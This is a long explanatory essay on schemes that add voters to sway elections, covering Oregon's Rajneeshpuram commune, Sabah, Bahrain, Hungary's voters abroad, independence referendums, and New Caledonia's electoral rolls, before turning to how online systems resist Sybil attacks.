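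In September, the commune began busing in homeless people from cities across the United States and offering them free food and shelter. The New Republic's *Bhagwan's Biggest Gamble* puts the cost at more than $1 million and the number of guests at up to 3,500. Loudspeaker announcements at dinner reminded guests that they could register to vote. Some guests said the commune withheld food or bedding from people who refused to register, and one said he was beaten. Followers also made more than 700 people ill by contaminating salad bars in the county's main town with salmonella, apparently to test a way of keeping opponents at home on election day.

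The commune delivered over 3,000 registration cards, having spent roughly $300 on each. But on 10 October, the county clerk, Sue Proffitt, rejected every new application in the county. She told a group of homeless applicants that she had reason to believe there were "organized efforts to fraudulently register people", according to AP's *Wasco clerk rejects new voters* (1984). Oregon's secretary of state, Norma Paulus, then required each new applicant to attend a hearing. At the first one, officials accepted 14 of about 200 people. The commune gave up, only 249 of its residents voted, and almost all the homeless guests had left by the end of the year.

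We can't know whether the guests would have voted as their hosts wanted, but paying to have them there for two months evidently didn't make them loyal. After the commune's leaders scolded them at a mass meeting in September, 225 of them went straight to the nearest bus depot. Many said they felt tricked.

Officials stopped the scheme by acting before the election, but their rule was so blunt that it would also have turned away a nurse who had moved to the county for a new job. The rule did at least apply to both sides. Some Oregonians who lived elsewhere had vowed to outvote the commune by registering in Wasco County, which was equally illegal. The Oregon Daily Emerald (1984) reported that only 19 of the first 174 hearing notices went to Rajneesh's commune.

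### Identity cards in Sabah

For years, people in Sabah, a Malaysian state on Borneo, alleged that officials had run a secret "Project IC" to give immigrants, mostly Muslims from the Philippines and Indonesia, the identity cards that prove Malaysian citizenship. *What is Project IC and why is PBS bringing it up again* (Santos, 2022) says the project's alleged aims were to increase the Muslim share of the population and to bring down a state government led by the largely Christian party PBS.

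A royal commission heard 211 witnesses and published its report in 2014. Immigrants testified that they had received citizens' cards within a few years of arriving and had voted, according to the Malay Mail (2014). The commission found that Project IC had "more likely than not" existed, according to The Star's *RCI report* (2014). But the commission blamed criminal syndicates and corrupt officials who sold the cards, and it did not establish that politicians had run the scheme. Mahathir Mohamad, who was prime minister for most of the period, testified that he had only recently heard of it.

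These findings show that people who weren't entitled to vote did vote, whoever was behind it. It's doubtful that their votes brought down PBS, despite what its supporters believe, because the party narrowly won the 1994 state election and then lost power when its own members defected. In *Sabahans' vote devalued by dirty electoral roll*, the election reform group Bersih 2.0 wanted the masterminds put on trial. The inquiry reported two or three decades late, so it could explain what happened but couldn't undo the election results.

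### Passports in Bahrain

Bahrain has a Sunni monarchy and a Shia majority. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the opposition has long accused the government of fast-tracking citizenship for selected Sunni foreigners, many of whom serve in the army and police. The accusation gained weight in 2006, when Salah al-Bandar, a government adviser, leaked a 216-page dossier describing a secret effort to influence elections and weaken the Shia. According to the Bahrain Center for Human Rights' *Al Bander Report*, the dossier included nearly 200 pages of cheques, receipts and other records. The government deported al-Bandar to Britain.

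The number of new citizens is disputed. Bahrain's interior minister replied that the country had naturalised just 4,971 Asians in 56 years (Toumi 2006, *4,971 Asians 'given Bahrain nationality in 56 years'*). The Bahrain Center for Human Rights later estimated about 30,000 exceptional naturalisations in ten years. Both figures could be roughly right, because the minister seems to have counted only South Asians, while the opposition was also complaining about Arabs from other countries.

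These voters seem more likely to have backed their sponsor than those in Oregon, since many of them depended on the state for their jobs. A leaked cable from the US Embassy in Manama (2006) relayed reports that the security forces had mobilised their personnel to vote for pro-government candidates. According to the cable, votes from ten general polling centres, where critics suspected tampering, decided three races.

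Even so, naturalisation may have mattered less than how the districts were drawn. The main Shia party won 17 of the 40 seats in the lower house in 2006, but the Washington Institute noted that some Shia districts had as many as 20,000 voters and Sunni ones only a few thousand. With districts this unequal, the government could keep its majority without adding any voters. It has also revoked citizenship, and Alsabeehg (2021) treats revocation and political naturalisation as two peculiar features of the same citizenship system. No independent court or election commission ever tested the dossier's claims, so the case remains well supported but unproven.

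### Hungary's voters abroad

About two million ethnic Hungarians live in countries around Hungary, mostly on land it lost after the First World War. In 2010, Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats in parliament and soon offered these Hungarians citizenship without requiring them to move to Hungary. A later reform let them vote by post for national party lists, which fill 93 of the 199 seats.

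Unlike in Westminster, officials count these votes separately, so we know how the new voters voted. Tóka's *The 2018 Hungarian National Elections* (2019) reports that 95 per cent of them chose Fidesz in 2014 and 96 per cent in 2018. They cast only 2.4 per cent of the valid votes in 2014. But Fidesz won 133 seats that year, exactly the number it needed to amend the constitution alone, and The Orange Files' *2014 National Assembly Election* attributes the last of those seats to the postal votes. This is the clearest real example of new voters giving a party enough seats to change a country's constitution. Fidesz lost its two-thirds majority at a by-election within a year.

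Rajczyk (2026), in *Znaczenie głosowania zagranicznego w wyborach parlamentarnych na Węgrzech*, cites an estimate that postal votes brought Fidesz two seats in 2022. Fidesz won 135 seats in total, so it would have kept its two-thirds majority without those two.

In April 2026, Fidesz lost power after 16 years. The opposition party Tisza won 141 seats and Fidesz 52, according to Diplomacy & Trade's *All Votes Counted, Tisza Takes Supermajority* (2026). Fidesz still took 84 per cent of the 335,595 valid postal votes, which cut Tisza's lead in the list vote from about 1.16 million to 930,000. Fidesz would have needed about 1.3 million more postal voters, splitting the same way, to draw level on the lists. No court or regulator stopped the scheme, but it was too small to save a government that had lost most voters at home.

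Hungarians who have emigrated but kept an address in Hungary must vote in person, often after a long journey to a consulate. They lean strongly towards the opposition. In the 2024 European election, Tisza won more than half the votes cast at consulates and Fidesz 19 per cent. The European Court of Human Rights accepted the different arrangements in 2015, but election observers from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe still found that they affected the equality of the vote, and criticised the weak safeguards on postal ballots, which third parties may collect (ODIHR, *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions*, 2026). Hungarian monitoring groups reported in Political Capital (2026) that organisations close to Fidesz had collected ballots door to door in Romania and Serbia, and that thousands of ballot papers went to people who had died.

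The voters abroad have some claim to take part. Many feel Hungarian, and Hungarian governments fund their schools and speak for them abroad, but few Hungarian laws apply to them. One small opposition party wanted to restrict their voting rights, but no other party agreed, and Tisza promised only to give all Hungarians abroad the same way of voting. That would remove the most suspicious part of the system without taking away anyone's vote.

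### When immigration is not a plot

Some politicians and commentators claim that ordinary immigration is a scheme to replace a country's voters. The best-known version is the "Great Replacement", a phrase the French writer Renaud Camus popularised in 2011. A gunman who murdered 51 people at two mosques in New Zealand in 2019 used the phrase as the title of his manifesto.

Cases like the ones above make the claim of a replacement plot seem more credible, but they rest on a different kind of evidence. In Westminster, investigators found a numerical target and a list of marginal wards. In Oregon, the organisers paid for the buses and handed in the registration cards. People who believe in a replacement plot usually point only to the number of immigrants and to which party currently gets more of their votes, and neither shows a plan. Most immigrants come for work, family or safety, and governments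 of all parties have admitted them. Even in Sabah, the scandal was that people obtained citizens' cards they weren't entitled to, and many of them had first come to escape a war or find a job.

Immigrants would also be a poor choice for such a plot. They typically wait years for citizenship, many never apply, and those who become citizens can vote for anyone. Pew Research Center estimated that close to half of naturalised citizens who voted in the 2024 US presidential election chose Donald Trump, who had promised mass deportations. People can still reasonably argue that a country should admit fewer immigrants or consult voters more about immigration. But someone who alleges a plot should be able to show who planned it and how the planners selected people for the way they would vote.

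### Intent, residence, delay and consent

Critics and courts have judged these schemes mainly by what the sponsor intended. That worked in Westminster because the council wrote its plans down, but a more careful politician would leave no such record. Without one, we can ask whether the government would have admitted the same people if it had expected them to vote the other way. Fidesz might still have offered citizenship to Hungarians abroad, since it had cared about them for years. It is much less likely to have chosen the same voting rules, which made voting easy for the group that supported Fidesz and difficult for the one that didn't.

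As with the orphans, a sponsor's bad motive doesn't cancel the new voters' own claims. Residence is a better guide to those claims, because residents will have to live under the government they help elect. Oregon could fairly reject people who planned to leave after the election. But a residence test would have accepted the buyers in Westminster and the settlers in Antelope, who had moved in. It would be weaker still for digital minds, since a company could run its copies in whichever district it wanted to win.

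Even a short waiting period can hinder a sponsor. Oregon's 20-day residence requirement forced the commune to house thousands of restless guests for weeks. But a waiting period does little against a government that can waive it, as Bahrain's is accused of doing, so the people who apply the rule need to be independent of those who benefit from it.

Consent is the hardest test to apply, because several groups could claim the right to give it. The homeless people in Oregon accepted a free bus ride, but many say nobody told them why they were invited. Hungarians abroad applied for citizenship themselves. Hungary's existing voters had a referendum on the idea in 2004, but it failed because too few took part. Parliament then approved the citizenship law in 2010 by 344 votes to 3, with most of the opposition in favour, but Fidesz passed the new electoral system, which gave citizens abroad the vote,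 largely on its own.

Existing voters can't have a veto, though. Swiss men refused to give women the vote in 1959, and their refusal didn't weaken the women's claim. Lack of consent gives more reason for suspicion when a party adds voters just before an election it might lose than when a country ends an old exclusion.

Officials can reject a false registration before an election, and courts can punish the sponsor afterwards. Deciding what to do is much harder when someone in Sabah improperly received an identity card in the 1980s, has lived there ever since, and has children who have never lived in another country. Cancelling the card would correct the electoral roll, but after 40 years it would also exclude someone who, by almost any principle of membership, now belongs to the demos.

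## Who was allowed to vote on independence, from Quebec to New Caledonia?

Most voters in an ordinary election accept the existence of the country they are voting in. An independence referendum asks whether that country should continue in its present form, so its organisers can't draw their list of voters from an agreed people. Peace conferences, regional parliaments and the United Nations have instead decided who could vote, using birthplace, residence, citizenship or descent.

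The losing side often believes that a fairer choice of voters would have reversed the result. We can sometimes check this by comparing the margin with roughly how many people the eligibility rule let in or kept out.

### Upper Silesia's returning emigrants

After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles let the people of Upper Silesia, a German mining region with a large Polish-speaking population, vote on whether to belong to Germany or Poland. Anyone aged 20 or over could vote if they were born in the region, wherever they lived, or had settled there long before. Polish negotiators had reportedly asked for the birthplace rule because they hoped Polish miners who had moved to western Germany would vote for Poland.

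Letting people born in Upper Silesia return to vote in the March 1921 plebiscite helped Germany, although Poland had asked for the rule. Roughly 182,000 people came from elsewhere in Germany, many on special trains, and only about 10,000 came from Poland. Together they were about one in six voters. Germany won by about 707,000 votes to 479,000.

Even if everyone who came from Germany voted for Germany and everyone who came from Poland voted for Poland, Germany would still have won without them, by about 525,000 to 469,000, or 53 per cent instead of 60. But under the treaty, the Allies had to consider the result in each commune when they drew the border, and the returning voters could easily have changed the result in a closely divided commune. The Allies couldn't agree on a line, Polish insurgents rose in May, and the League of Nations divided the region that October. Poland got about a third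 of the land and most of the coal mines. Most of the returning voters had gone home to places where the new border hardly affected them.

### Quebec's new citizens

In October 1995, Quebec voted on whether to become sovereign. Canadian citizens aged 18 or over could vote if they had lived in the province for six months, and other Canadians had no vote. The No side won by 2,362,648 votes to 2,308,360, a lead of 54,288, or just over one percentage point.

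Quebec's separatist government ran the referendum, but the federal government decided who became a citizen. It sent extra citizenship judges to the province that autumn to clear a backlog of applications. About 43,900 people in Quebec became citizens during 1995, some 11,400 of them in October. Separatists assumed, probably rightly, that nearly all the new citizens would vote No.

Even so, the new citizens can't have decided the result by themselves. If all 43,900 had voted No, the No side would still have won without them by more than 10,000 votes. Many had also become citizens in the ordinary way, months before the campaign. The separatists still had a fair complaint about the hurry, since the federal government would probably have moved more slowly if it had expected the applicants to vote Yes.

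Limiting the vote to French speakers would have changed the result. Surveys suggest that about 60 per cent of them voted Yes, while almost everyone else voted No. On the night of the defeat, Quebec's premier, Jacques Parizeau, blamed money and ethnic votes. But his side had never proposed to exclude English speakers or immigrants, which would have meant founding a state while denying that many of its residents belonged to it.

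Quebec's boundary was in dispute as well as its voter list. The Cree, an Indigenous people whose lands cover much of northern Quebec, held their own referendum a few days earlier, and 96 per cent voted against leaving Canada with Quebec. Their leaders argued that if Canada could be divided, so could Quebec. The separatists never found a very good answer, because they were also claiming that a minority within a larger country could be a people with its own right to decide.

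### Scots at home and abroad

Scotland's referendum in September 2014 was calmer, partly because both governments had agreed that the Scottish Parliament would choose the voters. It chose residents, so a French or Polish citizen living in Glasgow could vote, but a Glaswegian who had moved to London couldn't. The parliament also lowered the voting age to 16. Independence lost by 2,001,926 votes to 1,617,989.

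The lower voting age made little difference, since about 110,000 people aged 16 and 17 registered and the margin was 384,000 votes. About 750,000 Scots lived elsewhere in Britain. If they had all voted, more than three-quarters would have had to choose independence to reverse the result, and there is no sign that they favoured it so strongly. Most of them probably leaned against it, since independence would have put a border between them and their families.

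Scotland might well have voted for independence if only residents born there had been allowed to vote. In a large survey by academics at the University of Edinburgh, about 53 per cent of voters born in Scotland said they had voted Yes, compared with 28 per cent of those born elsewhere in the United Kingdom. The Yes lead among Scottish-born voters is small enough for sampling error to matter.

Few nationalists complained about this. The Scottish National Party had argued for years that anyone who lived in Scotland and wanted to belong there was Scottish, so it could not easily call those votes illegitimate afterwards. People seem to have accepted the referendum more because the voting rule was agreed beforehand, for reasons that did not depend on the expected result, than because it was based on residence rather than birth.

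### Western Sahara's unfinished list

In Western Sahara, an argument over who could vote prevented a referendum on independence. Spain withdrew from its colony there in 1976. Morocco took most of the territory and fought the Polisario Front, which wanted independence for the native Sahrawi people. In 1991 the two sides stopped fighting and agreed that the UN would hold a referendum early the next year.

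Morocco and Polisario disagreed about who was Sahrawi. Polisario wanted an electorate based on Spain's last census, which counted about 74,000 people in 1974. Morocco argued that the census had missed many nomads and refugees, and put forward tens of thousands of other applicants, many of whom lived in Morocco. The UN then widened the rules to include, for instance, people with a Sahrawi father born in the territory. Officials interviewed applicants one by one while tribal elders from each side testified about the applicants' families.

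By early 2000 the officials had interviewed about 198,000 people and accepted just over 86,000. They accepted only about 2,100 of 51,000 from the tribal groups that the two sides disputed most. The rejected applicants, most of them sponsored by Morocco, filed most of the more than 130,000 appeals. The UN could have spent years hearing these appeals, and Morocco showed little interest in a vote it now looked likely to lose.

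In 2003 the UN envoy James Baker proposed extending the vote to people who had lived in the territory since 1999, many of them Moroccan settlers. Polisario accepted, to general surprise. Settlers might well have been a majority of the voters, but Morocco refused because it would no longer accept independence as an option on the ballot.

The UN has never held the referendum. The ceasefire collapsed in 2020, and Morocco controls about four-fifths of the territory. Many Sahrawis live in refugee camps in Algeria that have existed since at least 1976. In October 2025 the Security Council backed negotiations based on Morocco's plan for autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty, though the resolution still mentions self-determination. The delay has mostly helped Morocco, which shows a danger in requiring both sides to approve the voter list, because the side that already holds the territory can refuse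 to finish it.

### New Caledonia's bargain

New Caledonia, a group of Pacific islands that France annexed in 1853, has held its referendums on independence, but people there still disagree about who should vote in local elections. The Indigenous people, the Kanak, were about 41 per cent of the population at the 2019 census. The rest are mainly of European, other Pacific island or mixed descent.

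Kanak distrust of newcomers has good historical grounds. In 1972, during a nickel boom, the French prime minister Pierre Messmer wrote to a colleague that France could avoid Indigenous nationalist demands in the long run only if people from outside the Pacific became the majority in New Caledonia. He recommended sending French citizens there in large numbers. Most allegations of demographic engineering rest on much weaker evidence.

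Kanak leaders nevertheless agreed in 1983 that other long-established communities, whom they described as victims of history, could share in deciding the islands' future. Dozens of people died in the violence of the following years. In 1998 the French government, the pro-independence leaders and the loyalists, who wanted to remain French, agreed in the Nouméa Accord that France would transfer powers to local institutions over about 20 years and then hold a vote on full sovereignty. In return for waiting, the independence movement wanted an assurance that new arrivals would not outvote it.

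### Two special rolls

The accord led France to create two special electoral rolls in addition to the general roll used for French presidential, parliamentary and municipal elections. The referendum roll was only for the votes on sovereignty. The provincial roll is for electing the three provincial assemblies, some of whose members also form the territory's Congress.

People could join the referendum roll if they had lived in New Caledonia continuously for 20 years by the end of 2014. Several other groups also qualified, including people who were born in the islands and had their main interests there, and Kanak with customary civil status, a separate legal status governed by Kanak custom.

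The provincial roll caused more trouble. The accord limited it to people established in New Caledonia for "a certain length of time" (translated from the French quoted in an Assemblée nationale report), and the signatories disagreed about what this meant. In 1999 the French Constitutional Council took it to mean ten years' residence, whenever someone arrived, so newcomers would have kept qualifying after a decade. Kanak leaders said they had agreed to something else, and in 2007 France amended its constitution to give them what they wanted. Since then the provincial roll has been a frozen electorate, meaning one with a fixed cut-off date. Only people who had settled before 8 November 1998, and those of their children who met certain conditions, could join it.

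The two rolls therefore excluded different people. A nurse who moved to Nouméa, the capital, and registered to vote in 1996 could vote in provincial elections after ten years, but had arrived too late to vote on independence. A couple who came in 1999 could vote in neither. Their daughter, born in Nouméa early in 2000, could vote in the 2018 independence referendum but not for the provincial assembly. Gosselin (2026), in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des lois constitutionnelles*, calls it a paradox that the referendum roll became the longer of the two. In 2021 it held 185,004 names, compared with 177,157 on the provincial roll.

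### What the international bodies decided

In *Gillot v France*, 21 French citizens living in New Caledonia complained to the UN Human Rights Committee that residence rules excluded them from votes on the territory's future. They challenged the ten-year rule for the 1998 referendum that approved the accord, and the 20-year rule for the later votes on sovereignty. In 2002 the committee found no violation. It accepted that a vote on self-determination could be limited to people with sufficiently strong ties to the territory, and that the residence periods were not disproportionate for that purpose.

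*Py v France* was about the provincial roll. Benoît Py, an academic who had moved from mainland France in 1995, could not vote for the Congress because he had not lived in New Caledonia for ten years. The European Court of Human Rights rejected his complaint in 2005. It thought ten years might seem long for an electoral residence rule, but that the islands' violent recent history and transitional status justified it.

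Defenders of the frozen roll often cite both decisions as stronger support than they provide. *Gillot* was about referendums, which are rare and decide a special question. *Py* was about ordinary local elections, but the rule Py challenged would have let him vote once he had stayed for ten years. Two years later, the constitutional amendment replaced that wait with a permanent exclusion for anyone who had arrived too late.

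### Three referendums

New Caledonia voted on full sovereignty three times, as the accord allowed.

| Referendum | Turnout | For independence | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | 81.0% | 60,199 (43.3%) | 78,734 (56.7%) |
| October 2020 | 85.7% | 71,533 (46.7%) | 81,503 (53.3%) |
| December 2021 | 43.9% | 2,747 (3.5%) | 75,720 (96.5%) |

Independence lost even with the restricted roll. In 2020 the margin was 9,970 votes, and the general roll had about 34,000 more names than the referendum roll. Most of these extra voters had come from mainland France, where few people have any reason to want New Caledonia to leave, so letting them vote would almost certainly have widened the defeat. Kanak voters alone would almost certainly have chosen independence, because support for it closely follows ethnic lines. A stricter residence rule would have produced a tie if it had removed about 10,000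 more opponents of independence than supporters.

The last referendum took place during a Covid outbreak that had hit Kanak families particularly hard. The independence parties asked for a delay, partly so that people could observe long mourning customs. France refused, and the parties told their supporters to stay at home. In the Loyalty Islands, where nearly everyone is Kanak, fewer than one voter in 20 took part.

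Nobody can say how the third referendum would have gone without the boycott. If everyone who chose independence in 2020 had done so again, the 75,720 votes cast against it would still have defeated it by about 4,000. But independence had gained 11,300 votes between the first two referendums, and the other side only 2,800. If both had gained the same again, independence would have lost by about 1,400 votes out of 167,000. This is a crude projection, but it explains why the independence movement has never accepted the third result. The loyalists reply that the vote was lawful and that a party can't cancel a referendum by boycotting it.

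### Who has the better claim?

The referendums were supposed to end the transition, but the provincial roll stayed frozen while the population changed. According to the summary in the Sénat's *Intégration des natifs au corps électoral provincial de Nouvelle-Calédonie* (2026), the share of people on the general roll who could not vote in provincial elections rose from 7.5 per cent in 1999 to 19.3 per cent in 2023. Some of this increase came from better record-keeping. Gosselin explains that officials automatically enrolled many people on the general roll before the 2018 referendum, and the excluded share rose from 15 to 20 per cent that year.

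The excluded residents have a strong case under almost any principle that theorists propose. They pay local taxes and obey local laws, and many have spent most of their adult lives in the islands. Someone who arrived in 1999 at age 25 is now past 50 and has never been able to vote for the people who run the province. France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, advised in 2023 that the restrictions would over time go further than the accord required. The accord also planned for a transition of about 20 years, but its defenders now ask people to accept a cut-off date from 28 years ago.

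The Kanak case for restricting the vote rests on how newcomers arrived and what each side promised. France governed the islands, controlled migration to them and had at least once considered using migration to defeat the independence movement. If France can also decide when newcomers get the vote, the Kanak have little protection against becoming a permanent minority in their own country. Kanak leaders agreed to share the decision with the established communities, and in their view the limited roll was France's side of the agreement. Opening the roll before a new agreement is reached would take away one of their few bargaining advantages.

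The Kanak argument seems stronger for the votes on sovereignty, because those votes were meant to complete a decolonisation, and someone who had lived in New Caledonia for five years could usually move back to France if the result went against them. For provincial elections, the excluded residents have the better argument, because schools and roads matter to everyone who lives there and the exclusion has no end date. But provincial elections also affect the sovereignty dispute, since they decide who sits in Congress, and the parties that do well in them have more weight in negotiations over the islands' status. Kanak leaders therefore have reason to treat a change to the local franchise as a change to the terms of that dispute.

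### The unrest of May 2024

The French government tried to settle the matter without an agreement by proposing a constitutional amendment that would open the provincial roll to people with at least ten years' residence. Les Nouvelles calédoniennes, the main local news outlet, reported that the government was concerned that excluding nearly one voter in five might make the next election unconstitutional.

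The National Assembly approved the amendment on 14 May 2024, as rioting was already spreading through Nouméa and its suburbs. Fourteen people died in the following months, and the damage came to about €2 billion. Boudié and Delaporte (2024), in *Proposition de loi organique visant à reporter le renouvellement général*, trace the start of the crisis to the debate and vote on the bill. Poverty and unemployment among young Kanak surely made the unrest worse, but people had been demonstrating against the bill for weeks. President Macron suspended it in June, and the government later abandoned it.

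Emmanuel Tjibaou, a Kanak deputy in the French parliament, later told a committee that prudence and dialogue could have avoided the tensions, according to the record of the Assemblée nationale. He said an agreement to open the electoral roll was possible, and that the FLNKS, the main alliance of independence parties, had already accepted a bill to admit people born in the islands. By then, the dispute was at least as much about whether Paris could impose a change as about who should benefit from it.

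### From Bougival to the 2026 law

In July 2025, negotiators at Bougival, near Paris, signed a text meant to settle the whole question. It would have created a State of New Caledonia within the French constitution and a Caledonian nationality, held alongside French nationality. According to a committee record of the Assemblée nationale, Caledonian nationality would have carried the right to vote in every provincial election after the first. From then on, a change in who held that nationality would also have changed who could vote.

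The FLNKS rejected the text within weeks, although its delegates had signed it. A supplementary agreement in January 2026 did not gain the FLNKS's support. The Senate passed the constitutional bill in February, but the National Assembly rejected it on 2 April before debating its substance.

The provincial elections were already two years late, and the Constitutional Council had ruled that they must be held by 28 June 2026. Parliament therefore turned to a much smaller bill that added only voters born in New Caledonia. Of the voters born there, 10,575 were on the general roll but did not qualify for the provincial one. According to the Sénat, 4,145 of this group had customary civil status. So the provincial roll, which France had frozen mainly to protect the Kanak, excluded several thousand of them, because even people born in the islands had to meet conditions about their parents or their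 own residence.

In New Caledonia's Congress, 25 members supported the bill, 14 opposed it and 13 abstained. Gosselin reports that the group containing the FLNKS voted against it because there was no overall agreement, the timetable was too short and the courts might strike it down. The loyalists abstained because it left out voters' spouses and civil partners. The government had wanted to include those who had been with the voter for at least five years, an estimated 1,500 to 1,800 people, but the Senate refused.

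The French Senate passed the bill by 304 votes to 20 on 18 May, and the Assembly adopted it unchanged on 20 May. The Constitutional Council approved it on 28 May, a month before the election. Officials then enrolled the new voters automatically. Les Nouvelles calédoniennes (2026) put the final number of new voters at 10,519 and quoted a woman who had shouted for joy when she saw her name on the list.

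The unrest of 2024 did not recur. The law added fewer people than the earlier amendment would have, many of them were Kanak, and few people on either side wanted to call birth in the territory a weak tie. The independence parties had also accepted the same people on the referendum roll in 2017. The law still excluded about 27,000 people, roughly one in eight of those on the general roll.

### The elections of June 2026

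Turnout on 28 June was only 63.7 per cent. In the Southern Province, which contains Nouméa, the loyalist alliance won more than 41,000 votes, over 12,000 more than in 2019, according to *Loyalist surge in New Caledonia, but Congress remains balanced* (Maclellan, 2026). The independence parties did well in the other two provinces. They won 26 of the 54 seats in Congress and their opponents won 24, according to *Kaledonia Berriko independentistek aurrea hartu diete loialistei Kongresurako bozetan* (Berria, 2026). The last four went to Éveil océanien, a party that belongs to neither bloc and has roots among Pacific islanders from Wallis and Futuna.

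The new voters can't account for all of the loyalist alliance's 12,000 extra votes. About 9,240 new voters lived in the Southern Province, according to Nouvelle-Calédonie La 1ère's *Élections provinciales 2026 en Nouvelle-Calédonie* (2026), and at the average turnout they would have cast about 5,900 votes.

The new voters probably didn't put Éveil océanien into Congress either. To win any seats, a list needs votes from 5 per cent of registered voters. That came to 6,374 votes in the South, and the party got 8,399. Without the new voters the threshold would have been about 5,900, so the party would have missed it only if about 2,500 of its votes had come from them. That would be over 40 per cent of the votes the new voters cast, while the party took about a tenth of the vote in the province as a whole. The new voters could still have changed who won a single seat, which would have mattered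 in a chamber this evenly split.

The people who remained excluded might have mattered more. The most favourable case for the loyalists is that all 27,000 lived in the South, turned out at the average rate and voted loyalist. The published votes suggest that the alliance would then have gained about three seats, giving it 27 of the 54, one short of a majority. The effect is limited because the South has a fixed 32 seats in Congress, or 59 per cent, although it has 66 per cent of the voters on the provincial roll. New voters there can change how the parties divide those seats, but they can't take seats from the mainly Kanak provinces.

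Éveil océanien then joined the loyalists. On 10 July their candidate, Virginie Ruffenach, won the presidency of Congress by 28 votes to 26 (Gouvernement de la Nouvelle-Calédonie, *Virginie Ruffenach à la tête du Congrès de la Nouvelle-Calédonie*, 2026). Three weeks later Congress elected an eleven-member government, with six places for the new majority and five for the independence parties. Éveil océanien's leader, Milakulo Tukumuli, became the government's president.

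The FLNKS refused to join his delegation, which went to Paris in September to ask for financial help. In Les Nouvelles calédoniennes' *Pourquoi le FLNKS n’ira pas à Paris* (2026), it complained that its opponents had shut it out of the islands' institutions and that the French state was taking sides. The UPM, one of the smaller independence parties, now regards the Bougival text as dead but wants to keep the text's idea of a Caledonian nationality for later talks, according to Les Nouvelles calédoniennes' *L’UPM acte la fin de Bougival et se tourne vers 2027* (2026).

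In late November the French overseas minister, Naïma Moutchou, said she would respect the local parties' choice not to resume those talks before the president's term ends in 2027. But she also mentioned possible changes in the meantime to the law that governs the islands' institutions, Les Nouvelles calédoniennes' *Avenir institutionnel* (2026) reported. For now, someone who moved to Nouméa in 1999 can vote for the next French president, who will help decide New Caledonia's future, but still can't vote for its Congress.

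## How do online systems stop one participant from voting many times?

French officials could be fairly sure that each name on New Caledonia's rolls belonged to one person, because French citizens have birth records and identity papers. The organisers of an online vote often have only a list of accounts. If one person votes from 50 accounts, the count looks the same as if 50 people had voted that way.

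In computer science, a Sybil attack is an attempt to gain extra influence in a system by operating many identities. The name comes from a 1973 book about a woman whose psychiatrist diagnosed her with multiple personalities. Engineers have worked on the problem for more than 20 years, so their methods are the best available guide to whether a society could stop someone from voting through thousands of copies.

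### Why a network can't count its own members

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur proved that a large network can't in practice rule out multiple identities unless a central authority certifies who each participant is. He imagined participants who know one another only through messages, so a recipient has to work out whether messages from two identities come from two senders or one. Without an authority, the recipient can either test the identities directly or rely on other identities to vouch for them.

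A direct test sets a task that two participants could do but one couldn't, such as solving two hard puzzles within a minute. This works only if everyone's computer is about equally powerful. If the system has to admit people with old laptops, an attacker with 100 times as much computing power can pass as 100 people. Everyone must also be tested at the same time. Otherwise the attacker can use the same computer to pass the test as one identity after another, without limit.

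Vouching has similar weaknesses. If the system accepts any newcomer whom three members recommend, three dishonest members, or one who already has three identities, can recommend as many invented newcomers as they like. If members test newcomers at different times, an attacker can show a different identity to each group of members, and each group will vouch for the one it saw.

Without an authority, a network would therefore be safe only if its participants had nearly equal resources, it checked every identity at the same time, and it required more participants to vouch for an identity than there were attackers. Douceur thought these conditions unrealistic for any large network. He also noticed that some systems that seemed to have no authority actually relied on one. For instance, they identified computers by their internet addresses, which a central organisation hands out.

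An authority doesn't solve the whole problem either. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that the authority must still ensure that each participant gets exactly one identity, and that Douceur gives no method for doing so.

### Charging for each identity

The simplest defence is to tie influence to something that costs money. Some cryptocurrencies give participants influence in proportion to their computing power, and others in proportion to the coins they lock up. An attacker gains nothing by splitting computers or coins among many identities, because the total stays the same. But wealthier people can then buy more influence, and *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, a review of ways to verify unique people online, describes the resulting systems as plutocracies.

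The same is true of most decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which are online organisations whose members vote on shared funds and software, usually with one vote for each token they own. *Concave is the New Linear* (Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that only about 5 per cent of tokens are used in a typical vote, so an attacker may not need to buy many. In November 2023, somebody accumulated tokens to take over a DAO called Indexed Finance, which burned its own treasury to keep the attacker from getting it.

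Quadratic voting is meant to weaken the link between wealth and power. Casting *v* votes takes *v*² credits, so one vote takes 1 credit and two take 4. Someone with 100 credits can cast 10 votes, and someone with 10,000 can cast only 100. People can put more votes behind an issue they care about, but each extra vote takes more credits than the last.

Quadratic voting works only if each person has one identity. Someone who divides 100 credits equally among 100 identities can cast one vote from each, for a total of 100 votes instead of the 10 they could cast from a single identity. In general, splitting *w* credits equally among *n* identities gives √(*nw*) votes.

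Defenders of quadratic voting have argued that the cost of setting up identities would deter people from creating many of them. If each identity costs 1 credit to create, the best plan for someone with 100 credits is to create 50 identities and give each 1 credit to spend, which yields 50 votes. With 10,000 credits, the same plan yields 5,000 votes. Having 100 times as many credits therefore still buys 100 times as many votes, which the quadratic rule was supposed to prevent.

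Bennett and colleagues prove that any rule based only on how much each account holds has this weakness if each new account costs a fixed amount. A higher fee reduces the number of votes an attacker can buy, but that number still grows in proportion to the money spent. A fee that rose with the number of accounts a person held could work, but charging it would require knowing which accounts belonged to the same person.

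Researchers estimated the cost of an attack by replaying 50 past proposals from five DAOs under different voting rules. On Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange, matching the votes cast would have cost an average of $303 million under one token, one vote. Under quadratic voting, it would have cost an attacker with many accounts about $75,000, while the same money in a single account would have bought only 1/259 of the votes needed. These attacks were hypothetical, and more voters might have turned out to resist a real one. But their voting power would have had to rise about 4,000-fold to make the attack as expensive as under one token, one vote.

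*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) measured fake feedback in a public registry where users review AI agents. The study flagged 96.3 per cent of the feedback on one blockchain as coming from Sybil attacks. On another, it flagged 92.6 per cent, and the rate was the same for feedback that claimed to include proof of payment. People may fake feedback more readily than votes, but the results show how common fakes can become when new identities are cheap.

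Gitcoin, a platform that distributes grants using a form of quadratic voting, checked identities to stop people from voting many times. According to *Cryptoeconomics and Tokenomics as Economics* (2024), users had to submit at least one social media account and pay some tokens. This makes fake identities more expensive, but people can buy social media accounts.

### Asking who trusts whom

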